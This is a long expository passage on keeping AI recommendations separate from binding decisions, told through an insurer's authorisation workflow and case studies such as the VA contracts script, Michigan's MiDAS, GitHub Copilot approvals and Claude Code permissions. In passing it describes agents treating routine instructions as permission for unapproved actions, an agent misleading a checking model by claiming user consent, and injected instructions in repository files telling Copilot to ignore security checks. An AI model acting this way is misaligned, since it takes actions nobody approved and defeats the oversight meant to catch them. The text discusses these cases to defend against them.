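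In the table definition, the model's recommendation is recorded as "suggests denial" and the clinician's decision as "denied". The different wording helps when the data leaves these clearly named tables, as it usually does. If someone exports the data to a spreadsheet, deletes a few columns and emails it to a colleague, the colleague can still see that "suggests denial" is a recommendation. If both tables used "denied", the colleague would have to guess whether the entry came from the model or the clinician.

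In *Record Sufficiency*, a proposal for what records of decisions should contain, Brandes (2026) warns that people read status words too broadly, taking "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use". A useful test for a status name is whether a stranger who sees only that word would know if the case is settled.

Using separate lists of words for recommendations and decisions makes it harder to copy a recommendation into the decision by accident, because the `CHECK` rule makes the database reject "suggests denial" as an outcome. A developer could still write code that translates one into the other, but would have to do so deliberately. Separate lists do take more work than a shared one. With a shared list, a program can find overrides by checking whether two fields are equal, whereas separate lists need a small table that matches "suggests denial" with "denied".

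The model also needs a way to report that it hasn't evaluated something. On request 417, for example, it missed the scanned physiotherapy notes. If it can only answer "yes" or "no" to "Has the patient had physiotherapy?", it answers "no" when it hasn't read the page, and then suggests a denial. If it could answer "not evaluated", the clinician would know to open the attachment.

"Inconclusive", by contrast, means the model has read everything and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either answer. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model with the outputs YES, NO and TBD (to be determined). An organisation can also treat any YES or NO below a chosen confidence as TBD, so the paper recommends recording that threshold with each output. Shahid and colleagues also require a deliberate abstention to look different from silence, a timeout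 or a crash. If an insurer records all of these the same way, it can't tell whether to improve its model or its document scanner.

### The "munchable" contracts

In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a script at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the department could cancel them. The label was careless. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had finished the first version of the script on his second day. The script gave an AI model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and the model misread more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

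One of the labelled contracts paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the model had marked every field for this contract "not found". It still judged the contract munchable, partly because it had no evidence of "direct clinical support", so missing information became a reason to cancel. A "not evaluated" value, with an instruction to use it when information was missing, might have led an employee to read the contract.

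The department says people made every decision. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before the department cancelled or reduced any. Lavingia also said no contract ended "without human review", and that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The numbers are compatible with this. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica could identify only about two dozen cancelled contracts on the script's list, although it couldn't establish how many there were in total.

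But many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who had made the final decision to end a particular contract. If each cancellation had a decision record naming a person and a reason, the department could have supported its account contract by contract. The label "munchable" was also unhelpful because it sounds like an established property of the contract, and it fails the stranger test. "Script suggests cancelling; first 2,500 words read" is clumsier but much harder to misunderstand. There is no evidence that an official mistook the label for a decision, though Lavingia did deliver the list with the munchable contracts at the top.

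### Detection and decision in the EU's moderation database

The EU's public Digital Services Act Transparency Database distinguishes two kinds of automation. Under the Act, online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces must explain each time they remove or restrict a user's content. They send these explanations, called statements of reasons, to the database. By 16 November 2026 it listed more than 4.7 billion of them, according to Brandes.

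The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the current fields, last updated on 1 July 2025. Two of the required fields concern automation:

| Field | What it records | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| `automated_detection` | Whether automated means found the content | `Yes`, `No` |
| `automated_decision` | How far the decision to restrict it was automated | `AUTOMATED_DECISION_FULLY`, `AUTOMATED_DECISION_PARTIALLY`, `AUTOMATED_DECISION_NOT_AUTOMATED` |

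If software flags a video and a moderator then decides to remove it, the platform should enter `Yes` for detection and `AUTOMATED_DECISION_NOT_AUTOMATED` for the decision. If a user reports the video and software removes it, the right values are `No` and `AUTOMATED_DECISION_FULLY`. A single field called "automated" would not show whether software detected the video or decided to remove it.

The long values for `automated_decision` are clumsy, but they pass the stranger test because each one contains the name of its field, whereas a bare `Yes` could belong to any field. The field names are rather similar, and the Commission's own documentation mixes up their values. Its section on error messages still lists "Yes" and "No" as the only values `automated_decision` accepts.

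The schema is a weaker model for the insurer in other ways. It has no field for what the software recommended, and `AUTOMATED_DECISION_PARTIALLY` could describe either a moderator who studied the video or one who clicked through a queue. Platforms also submit statements only when they restrict something. If a moderator overrules the software and leaves a video up, the database receives no record of that decision, so nobody can use the database to calculate how often moderators agree with the software.

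Separate fields also don't ensure that platforms fill them in truthfully. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million statements from late 2023 and early 2024 and found that the social network X reported moderating everything manually, which contradicted its own transparency reports. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from 2024 and found that researchers' early concerns about the database still applied about a year after its launch.

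Brandes read 25 recent statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule, although the schema has a field for that explanation. Brandes also points out that requiring a field doesn't ensure a real answer. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case.

The insurer's `reason` field has the same weakness. In most databases, `NOT NULL` still allows blank text. A developer can forbid blanks with one more line, but a hurried clinician can still type "see file" for every case.

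## Enforcing who may set the final status

Even with separate tables, the model's program can record a denial if its login has write access to `decision`. The insurer needs software that blocks a final status until someone with authority has decided the case, even if a programmer makes a mistake.

### The states of a request

A state machine is a list of the states a case can be in and the moves allowed between them. The software refuses any move that isn't on the list. The insurer's state machine has five states:

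```
received --> recommended --> pending review --> decided --> communicated
                  |                                ^
                  +-------- automatic lane --------+
```

One program, the finalising program, is the only one that may record decisions. The other actors each have a narrower job:

| Move | Who or what may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New request → received | Doctor's office | The form is complete |
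| Received → recommended | The model's program | A recommendation exists for the current version |
| Recommended → decided | Finalising program, under the automatic approval rule | The request meets every condition in the rule |
| Recommended → pending review | Finalising program | The automatic approval rule doesn't apply |
| Pending review → decided | A person with authority over that outcome, through the finalising program | The person chose the outcome and saw the current version |
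| Decided → communicated | Letter program | The decision is still valid |
| Decided or communicated → pending review | Claims employee | The patient appeals or the request changes |

A request normally stays in "recommended" for less than a second while the finalising program checks the automatic approval rule. That rule covers only approvals, so request 417, for which the model suggests denial, goes straight to "pending review". Only a person can then move it to "decided", when the status field shows the outcome, such as "approved".

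### Four layers of enforcement

The insurer can enforce the table in four places, and a check at each one catches a mistake that the others miss.

**Separate service accounts.** A service account is a login that a program uses instead of a person. In many small systems every program logs in under the same name, say `claims_app`, so the database can't distinguish the model's program from the clinician's screen. The model's program could insert a denial with "Dr. Weber" in the `decided_by` field, and nothing in the row would show that Dr. Weber hadn't made the decision. With one account per program, the database can identify which program wrote each row. Dr. Weber also needs a personal login, and the finalising program should take the name from that login rather than from a field that another program filled in.

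**Database permissions and constraints.** Once the accounts are separate, the database can give each one different rights:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON recommendation TO model_writer;
GRANT SELECT         ON recommendation TO finaliser;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON decision       TO finaliser;
GRANT SELECT         ON decision       TO letter_program;
```

`SELECT` lets an account read a table and `INSERT` lets it add rows. None of these accounts can change or delete a row. The insurer can also store its list of who may issue which outcome in the database:

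```sql
CREATE TABLE authority (
  issuer   text NOT NULL,
  outcome  text NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (issuer, outcome)
);

ALTER TABLE decision
  ADD FOREIGN KEY (decided_by, outcome)
  REFERENCES authority (issuer, outcome);
```

If `authority` pairs the automatic approval rule only with "approved", the database rejects an automatic denial even if the finalising program has a bug. The database also catches code that bypasses the finalising program, such as an old, forgotten script for clearing a backlog, because that code still has to go through the database.

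But the database only compares names. A claims employee is allowed to deny a request because the patient's insurance has lapsed, and the `outcome` field records this as "denied", just as it does when a clinician denies a request on medical grounds. Unless the insurer splits "denied" into two outcomes, the database would also let that employee refuse a scan as medically unnecessary.

**A single program that may finalise cases.** The finalising program can check the circumstances of a decision as well as its form. When Dr. Weber presses "Deny" on request 417, it checks that:

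- her authority covers this kind of denial and hasn't expired
- the request is still pending review
- the request is still at the version that was on her screen
- she has given a reason

It then saves the decision and the new status together, so a crash can't leave one without the other. For automatic approvals, it checks the conditions in the rule, such as the list of treatments and the $5,000 limit. If six programs could finalise cases, the insurer would have to keep six copies of these checks up to date.

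*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a similar arrangement called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The system stores the model's answer as a dated record, and a separate rule decides whether to accept it. The model's confidence is stored as a number, but the system accepts a statement only on evidence that the rules can check, such as a quotation that appears in the source document. For the insurer, this is an argument against a rule like "approve if the model is 95% confident", because the only evidence is a number that came from the model.

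No case can become final while this program is down. An outage delays patients' approvals but doesn't cause wrong denials.

**A check when the outcome takes effect.** Suppose Dr. Weber denies request 417 at 4 p.m. on Tuesday because she finds no record of physiotherapy. At 6 p.m. the doctor's office sends the record, and at noon on Wednesday the letter program prepares the day's refusals. The denial passed every earlier check, but it is now out of date. The letter program can catch this if it compares the request version recorded in the decision with the current version just before it mails the letter. The same check can catch a row restored from an old backup.

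These layers leave out the database administrator, who can grant any account any right. A second person can help with that.

### The two-person rule

Banks have long required one employee to prepare a large payment and another to approve it before the money leaves. Two people then have to miss a typing error for it to go through, and a thief needs an accomplice. The software enforces the rule by comparing the two user names and refusing the payment if they match.

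Comparing user names works only if each name belongs to one person. Suppose a bank's payments team shares the login `payments`. The preparer and approver then always have the same user name, so the software blocks every payment, and somebody switches off the comparison to get salaries paid. From then on, one employee can prepare and approve a payment alone, and the record doesn't show whether one person or two did it.

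At the insurer, the model prepares and the clinician approves. If both act through `claims_app`, the insurer has the same problem as the bank. The problem can also arise less visibly, when a clinician lets an AI assistant work in a browser where she is logged in. The assistant could press "Deny", and the decision would be recorded under her name. An AI agent therefore needs its own account, with fewer rights than the person it works for.

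The insurer should also apply the rule to changes to the `authority` table and the automatic approval rule. If a developer proposes each change and the medical director approves it, neither can let the model issue denials without the other knowing. An administrator with full rights could still get around this, so the insurer should give very few people such rights.

### Approvals on GitHub

GitHub, a website where software teams store and change their code, is a working example of this. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Other people review it, and someone merges it into the main version. Administrators can require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge.

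A reviewer on GitHub can comment on a pull request, request changes or approve it, and only approvals count towards the number required to merge. For a long time, Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, could only comment. A team could ignore its opinion, but could not merge until a person approved.

On 1 September 2026 GitHub added two easily confused features, described in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Every Copilot review now contains an "approval assessment", which indicates whether Copilot rates the change as ready to approve. The assessment does not count towards merging, so it is a recommendation. Administrators can also let Copilot submit a real approval, which is part of a decision because it counts in the same way as a colleague's.

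Real approvals are off by default, and GitHub gives administrators control at three levels:

| Level | What administrators can do |
|---|---|
| Enterprise (a company with several organisations on GitHub) | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn them on or off everywhere, turn them on for chosen repositories, or let repository administrators decide |
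| Repository (one project's code) | Turn them on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

The file paths work much like the insurer's list of treatments for automatic approval. A team could let Copilot approve changes to its documentation, where mistakes do little harm, and require a person to approve changes to the code that handles payments.

Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's estimates that Copilot's reviews catch from 57% of issues at the cheapest level to 67% at the most thorough, which costs a median of $7.90 per review. An approval based on such a review could easily leave a third of the issues in the code. Human reviewers miss things too, and missed issues hardly matter for a spelling correction in a help page.

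The way Copilot gets its review instructions is more worrying. Teams can write these instructions in repository files, and GitHub notes that Copilot reads them from the branch under review, which contains the proposed changes. This makes new instructions easy to test, but it also lets someone proposing a change alter the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. That could lead to nothing worse than a bad comment when Copilot could only comment, but once its approval counts, someone could add a line telling it to ignore missing security checks. A sensible precaution is to leave the instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve.

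#### Stale approvals

If GitHub still counts a stale approval, nobody has to review the code that the author added after it. The Open Source Security Foundation's guidance, *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, warns that an attacker could use this gap to add dangerous code just before the merge.

GitHub records which changes a reviewer approved and can dismiss the approval as soon as those changes are altered, according to its *About protected branches*. Someone then has to approve again. An administrator has to switch this on for human approvals, and the UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* require it for new projects. Copilot's approval also lapses when someone adds to the change. Copilot doesn't automatically review the new version unless the team has set it to, so someone may have to ask.

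Dismissing every old approval can be tiresome on a large change with five reviewers. GitHub also lets teams keep earlier approvals valid but require approval from someone other than the author of the latest addition. It still recommends dismissing old approvals for teams worried that someone might slip unapproved code into an approved change.

Approval rules are hard to enforce correctly. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes gaps that the company closed only that year. Until then, GitHub could combine approvals from separate pull requests containing the same code, so a change could go through even though no single request had enough approvals. Someone could also prepare a merge on their own computer, add changes no reviewer had seen, and upload the result. GitHub now checks such a merge when it is about to take effect and rejects it unless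 it exactly matches the one GitHub would have made. Approval rules alone would not have caught the unreviewed changes.

#### Approving what you asked for

Copilot can also write code. A developer gives it a task, and it opens a pull request with the result. If the developer could then approve that pull request, one person would have both requested and approved the change. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that in repositories that require approvals, the developer's approval doesn't count and another reviewer has to approve. The rule was stricter in July 2025, when GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* stated that the developer who had assigned the task couldn't approve the pull request at all.

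GitHub can apply this rule because it records who gave Copilot the task. If a company uses another agent with its own account, the company may have to record who assigned each task itself. Otherwise the agent and the developer count as two people, which satisfies the two-person rule.

In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. A team that turns on Copilot approvals should check whether Copilot can approve pull requests its own agent wrote. Two copies of the same model may miss the same bug even if they have separate accounts, so the team should probably require a person's approval as well.

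In Claude Ship, Anthropic's competing product, the part that repairs code can't approve or merge anything, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). A separate part approves changes under a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores in the repository. With the right settings, a change can go through without human involvement. Anthropic advises teams to start in observe-only mode, which is a good way to find out how often the approvals would have been wrong.

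#### Ways around the rule

GitHub's approval rules do not apply to administrators unless a team ticks a box to include them. Anyone with permission to change the code can also report that an automatic test has passed, unless the team specifies which program GitHub should accept that result from. This is the shared-account problem again, since a "passed" result is only useful if the team knows who reported it. Since July 2026, administrators can also use GitHub's newer type of rules to set who may dismiss a review, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026). A reviewer's request for changes blocks the merge, and dismissing it removes the block.

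### AI agents that call tools

An AI agent not only recommends outcomes but also calls tools, which means it asks other software to run a command, delete a file or send an email. Each call can take effect within a second, so there may be no later step, like the letter program at noon, to catch a mistake. The recommendation therefore has to be separated from the decision at each call. The agent proposes an action, a rule or a person checks it, and a separate program carries out exactly the approved action.

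For example, the insurer uses an agent to tidy its document storage. The agent has no permission to delete anything. It sends a proposal to a program that does, and a manager approves it:

```
action:       delete folder
target:       scans/2019-duplicates
contents:     312 files, fingerprint 7c1e90
approved by:  M. Lind
approved at:  14:05
valid until:  14:15, for one use
```

At 14:08 another program saves 40 new scans in that folder. The folder's fingerprint no longer matches, so the deleting program does not delete it. If the approval had been a general permission to delete folders, the 40 scans would be gone. Similarly, if a manager approves the command "run cleanup.py" and the agent then rewrites `cleanup.py`, the approved command does something new, so the fingerprint has to cover the script's text as well.

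The time limit matters because an action that was safe at 14:05 may not be safe next week. The single-use limit stops the agent from repeating a payment. Handschuh and colleagues' system carries out each request at most once and requires a new identifier for a second attempt.

#### Checks by rule or by person

Nobody could approve every file that an agent reads. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a three-step "approval gate". Rules first block actions that are always forbidden, other rules then allow low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. They suggest sorting actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it, much as the insurer sorted its outcomes.

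The order matters because a forbidden action should stay forbidden even if a permissive rule also matches it. OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, goes further and runs a command only if the general policy, the list of allowed commands and, where required, the user all allow it, according to its *Exec approvals*. A system also needs a default for actions that nobody anticipated. When approvals are on, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models rejects any tool call that no rule or person has handled, according to the institute's *Tool Approval*.

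Running code that an agent has just written deserves particular care. By default, when Copilot's agent changes a project, GitHub waits for a person's approval before running the project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step to get test results faster. That may be reasonable for a project with no secrets, but the agent's code then runs before anyone has read it.

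#### Where to store approvals

An agent that can edit the list of approved actions can approve its own. The list should therefore be somewhere the agent can't write.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers users the choice "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that choosing this for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) saves a permanent rule in a settings file inside the project's folder. The agent routinely edits other files in that folder, so the settings file needs separate protection. In Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, the default rules block the agent from changing its own permission settings. Storing the permission rules outside the project folder seems more robust. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a version of this, in which a company uses a file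 in a separate private repository to forbid its developers from switching off permission prompts.

Permanent approvals also tend to be broader than users realise. A user who allows every command that starts with `python` has allowed nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and that many of these rules were this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

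### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same report. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no when the question is rarer and more interesting.

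Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The model behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

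The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic mode. Still, the gap is very large. The testers refused only six commands that the model had let through. Requiring approval from both would have caught about half a percentage point more of the dangerous commands than the model alone, so human review added almost nothing, at least for routine prompts.

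A model still shouldn't approve everything. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the checking model missed 17%. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had similarly taken routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had approved.

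Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's own explanations from the checking model, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent could mislead the checking model into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. GitHub introduced a similar mode for Copilot in October 2026. Thomas explains in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that a model lets clearly safe actions through and the rest wait for a person.

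Most organisations would probably do best to let rules or a checking model handle routine actions and to ask people only about the few that are costly or hard to undo. People may think carefully about an approval prompt that appears twice a day, but they are very unlikely to if it appears 200 times. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

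## Sending cases to a person by default

In the insurer's state machine, a request goes to a clinician unless it meets every condition for automatic approval. A developer could easily build this the other way round, so that a request goes to a clinician only if the program finds a reason:

```
Version A
  if the model suggests denial:        pending review
  otherwise:                           approved

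Version B
  if the model suggests approval
  and every other condition is met:    approved
  otherwise:                           pending review
```

On an ordinary day, both versions approve 600 requests and send 400 to review. On a day when the model crashes and returns nothing, Version A approves all 1,000 and Version B sends all 1,000 to clinicians. Version B has a **forced-review default**, which means a case stays in "pending review" unless it meets a condition that somebody wrote in advance.

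Lists of conditions for sending a case to a person tend to have gaps. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract* explains how to have a person check forms that software has read. In one example, a person checks every pay date that the software read with a confidence below 60, and 5% of those above 90. A pay date with a confidence of 75 matches neither condition, so nobody checks it. This is probably an oversight, since it is hard to see why anyone would want to check pay dates at 95 more often than those at 75.

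### Seven events that test the default

| Event | Safe behaviour | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns nothing | Try again, then send the request to review marked "not evaluated" | The program takes a blank to mean "no objection" |
| The output is malformed | Reject it, keep a copy for the developers, and send the request to review without a recommendation | The program guesses the nearest valid answer |
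| Confidence is low | Send the request to review marked "inconclusive" | The program picks the likelier answer |
| Data is missing | Keep the request open while someone obtains the data | The program counts missing evidence against the patient |
| The model version changes | Close the automatic lane until clinicians have checked the new version's answers | The old confidence threshold stays in force |
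| A deadline expires | Alert a supervisor and keep the request pending | The recommendation becomes the decision |
| The queue is full | Let requests wait, most urgent first, and show a manager the backlog | The program closes old requests or loosens its rules |

The first mistake can happen on GitHub, which handles missing test results in two different ways. Teams can require certain automatic tests to pass before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, if a whole group of tests doesn't run because the change touches no relevant files, the tests stay "Pending" and block the merge. But if GitHub skips a single job within a group, it marks the job "Success". GitHub may skip a job because an earlier job failed, and the skipped job may then not block the merge.

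There is a case for reporting skipped jobs as successes, since a team fixing a typo doesn't want to wait for a test that doesn't apply. CircleCI, which runs tests for GitHub users, planned to do this too, but dropped the plan so that required tests have to run and pass, according to CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*.

A safety check can also fail without anyone noticing. If Microsoft's content filter for AI models is down or too slow, the model's answer arrives unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in one field of the response, which developers will miss if they read just the answer.

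Security engineers usually want a system to refuse when something goes wrong. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes software for banks' security teams that rejects any finding in the wrong format and denies access if the record of who is asking and what they may see is missing. That is sensible for secret files, but an insurer that copied it would deny treatment whenever its model crashed, when the safe response for the patient is to mark the request as pending.

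The insurer has to set its threshold again when the model version changes, which is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. The new model might be more accurate and still attach a confidence of 95% to answers that the old one would have rated at 80%. Setting the threshold requires cases with known answers, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how many a similar system needs. In that system, an AI model grades answers and passes uncertain ones to a stronger model. With 96 known cases, the system needed a cautious threshold and passed on a median of 32%. With 384, it passed on 13%, and its error rate fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. A few hundred requests would therefore be a reasonable start for the insurer, but they can't just be old automatic approvals, because no clinician has checked those.

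Some commercial software has a setting that makes the common mistake of applying the system's recommendation when a person misses a deadline. Companies use Microsoft's access reviews to ask managers which employees still need access to a system. According to Microsoft, if a manager doesn't respond in time, the company can choose to leave access unchanged, remove it, approve it or "take recommendations". Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* describes how the last setting applies the software's own recommendation, for example to remove anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. An employee on parental leave could lose access because the manager was on holiday. That is a nuisance an administrator can quickly fix, but the same setting at the insurer would deny treatment to every patient whose request the clinicians didn't reach.

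The insurer could instead let a fixed rule approve overdue requests for treatments on the medical director's list. It would need to add that move to the state machine and would pay for some unnecessary scans. But a backlog would then cost the insurer money instead of saving it, giving it a strong incentive to hire enough clinicians.

### Michigan's unanswered questionnaires

The state of Michigan built a system with the opposite default. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS wasn't an AI model. It followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees, and a federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The judge's opinion in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* explains how a case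 moved through it:

1. MiDAS compared what employers reported paying with what a person had claimed. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire.
2. The person had 10 days to answer online, or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer came, the rules required a finding that the person had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person denied any intent.
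4. MiDAS sent out notices of the finding. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded repayment and a penalty, and could go on to seize tax refunds. The agency could also take part of the person's wages.

An unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud. The person may have moved house or stopped checking the agency's website after finding a job. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had received benefits in the first half of 2013, got her questionnaire through her online account in May 2014. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She later admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming, which was careless but doesn't show that she had lied about why she left her job.

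The mismatches were often unreliable too, because the agency spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $500 in every week of unemployment. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing data.

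The state eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In most of the reversed cases, the person had still received too much money but hadn't intended fraud. A forced-review default would have let the agency ask for the overpayment back while an investigator looked into intent.

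MiDAS had referred the other 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. This is much lower than 85%, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. It is still a very high error rate for findings that involved a person. Staff could use the same logic trees as the computer, and a person who must find fraud when a questionnaire goes unanswered has no more discretion than the software.

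The agency's consultants, CSG, had suggested a better approach, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions and an examiner would review them. But even this plan favoured the software's answer, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval only when disagreeing with it. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

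### Confidence thresholds

An insurer could add a confidence threshold to its automatic approval rule, so that it approves a request only if the model is, say, at least 95% confident. This makes sense only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, out of 100 answers a calibrated model gives with 95% confidence, about 95 are correct.

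Many models aren't well calibrated. For *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked two AI models to predict from the facts of 200 cases whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The models' stated probabilities differed from the actual results by an average of about 16 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 for GPT-5.5. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also built a system that settles clear cases and sends the rest to a person. After recalibration and other changes, it was right in 96.8% of the cases it settled, up from 85.9%, and only 0.5% of all cases were both wrong and unreviewed. These figures imply that it settled only about one case in six, which means much of the safety came from sending more cases to people.

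Even a perfectly calibrated model can't tell the insurer where to put the threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this from four numbers:

- *q*, the probability that the model's answer is right
- *L*, the loss if a wrong answer goes through
- *c*, the cost of a review
- *r*, the probability that the answer is still wrong after a review

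Accepting the answer has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*, and reviewing it has one of *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose the insurer times its clinicians and finds that a proper review takes 12 minutes, not the five it had assumed. At $150 an hour, a review costs $30. If reviewers leave 5% of answers wrong, the insurer should review a $1,000 scan when the model's confidence is below 92%. For a $100 knee brace the threshold is 65%, and for a $20,000 operation it is just under 95%. A single threshold would be wrong for most treatments. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) weighs similar costs to choose which social media posts human moderators should check.

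Every number except *q* depends on judgement, and *L* depends on whose losses count. If the insurer counts only its own money, a wrongful denial counts as a saving. If it values the patient's delay and pain at $5,000, the formula gives a threshold of 94.4%, so a denial with 96% confidence would become final without a clinician. If all 400 daily denials had that confidence and the model were calibrated, 16 patients a day would lose treatment by mistake. The formula can help set thresholds for automatic approvals, but the insurer has already ruled out automatic denials at any confidence level.

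#### Why low confidence shouldn't be the only trigger

If clinicians see only the requests where the model's confidence is low, they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. For example, a physiotherapy report might be legible but belong to another patient with the same name. If the model reads the report correctly and recommends approval with 98% confidence, any threshold below 98% would let the request through without review.

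A model's confidence carries some information about which cases need review. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used a model to identify when cancer patients had started a new stage of treatment. In their simulation, clinicians had to review 81.9% of patients, chosen at random, before only 5% of the group still had an uncorrected mistake. When clinicians started with the patients where the model was least confident, they had to review 62.2%.

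A third method needed only 44.6%. It used how often clinicians had corrected the model on similar cases to send the least reliable kinds to review first. This worked because the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of cases. For example, changes of treatment involving a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but about a third of the model's errors. The study covered only 136 patients with one type of cancer and used a small model, so the percentages may not carry over to an insurer, but the method probably does, since the insurer already stores each override next to the recommendation it corrected. If clinicians keep overruling the model on scanned attachments, the insurer can send every request with one to review.

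Confidence also doesn't measure the stakes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers with limited time should rank cases by the chance of a mistake, its consequences, the cost of a review and whether a review could fix the mistake. In the paper's own test, this ranking nearly tied with a simpler one on one measure and did better on another, so the gain may be modest. Still, a request for chemotherapy at 90% confidence should probably be reviewed before one for a knee brace at 70%.

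### The staffing sum

A forced-review default works only if there are enough people to do the reviews. At 12 minutes each, the insurer's 400 daily reviews take 80 hours. If each clinician can spend seven hours a day reviewing, the insurer needs 12 clinicians, who have 84 hours between them each day. Even then, if one clinician is out sick, 15 requests are left unfinished that day.

Suppose the insurer has only ten reviewers. They finish 350 requests a day, so the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,000 after 20 working days. The insurer then has roughly four choices.

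It can hire more clinicians. Two more would stop the backlog growing, but they could take on only 20 extra requests a day and would need 50 working days to clear it. Four more would clear it in about 12. At $150 an hour, each clinician costs $1,050 a day. Hiring keeps the AI's recommendation separate from the binding decision, but managers are more likely to postpone it than any other option.

The insurer can also reduce the number of requests that need review. If clinicians approve nearly every request for some treatment after the model has recommended denial, the insurer could stop requiring authorization for that treatment. Removing 50 such requests a day would stop the queue from growing without taking a human decision away from any patient. Letting the model finalize the 50 "clearest" denials would also stop the growth, but the model's recommendation would then become the binding decision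 for those patients.

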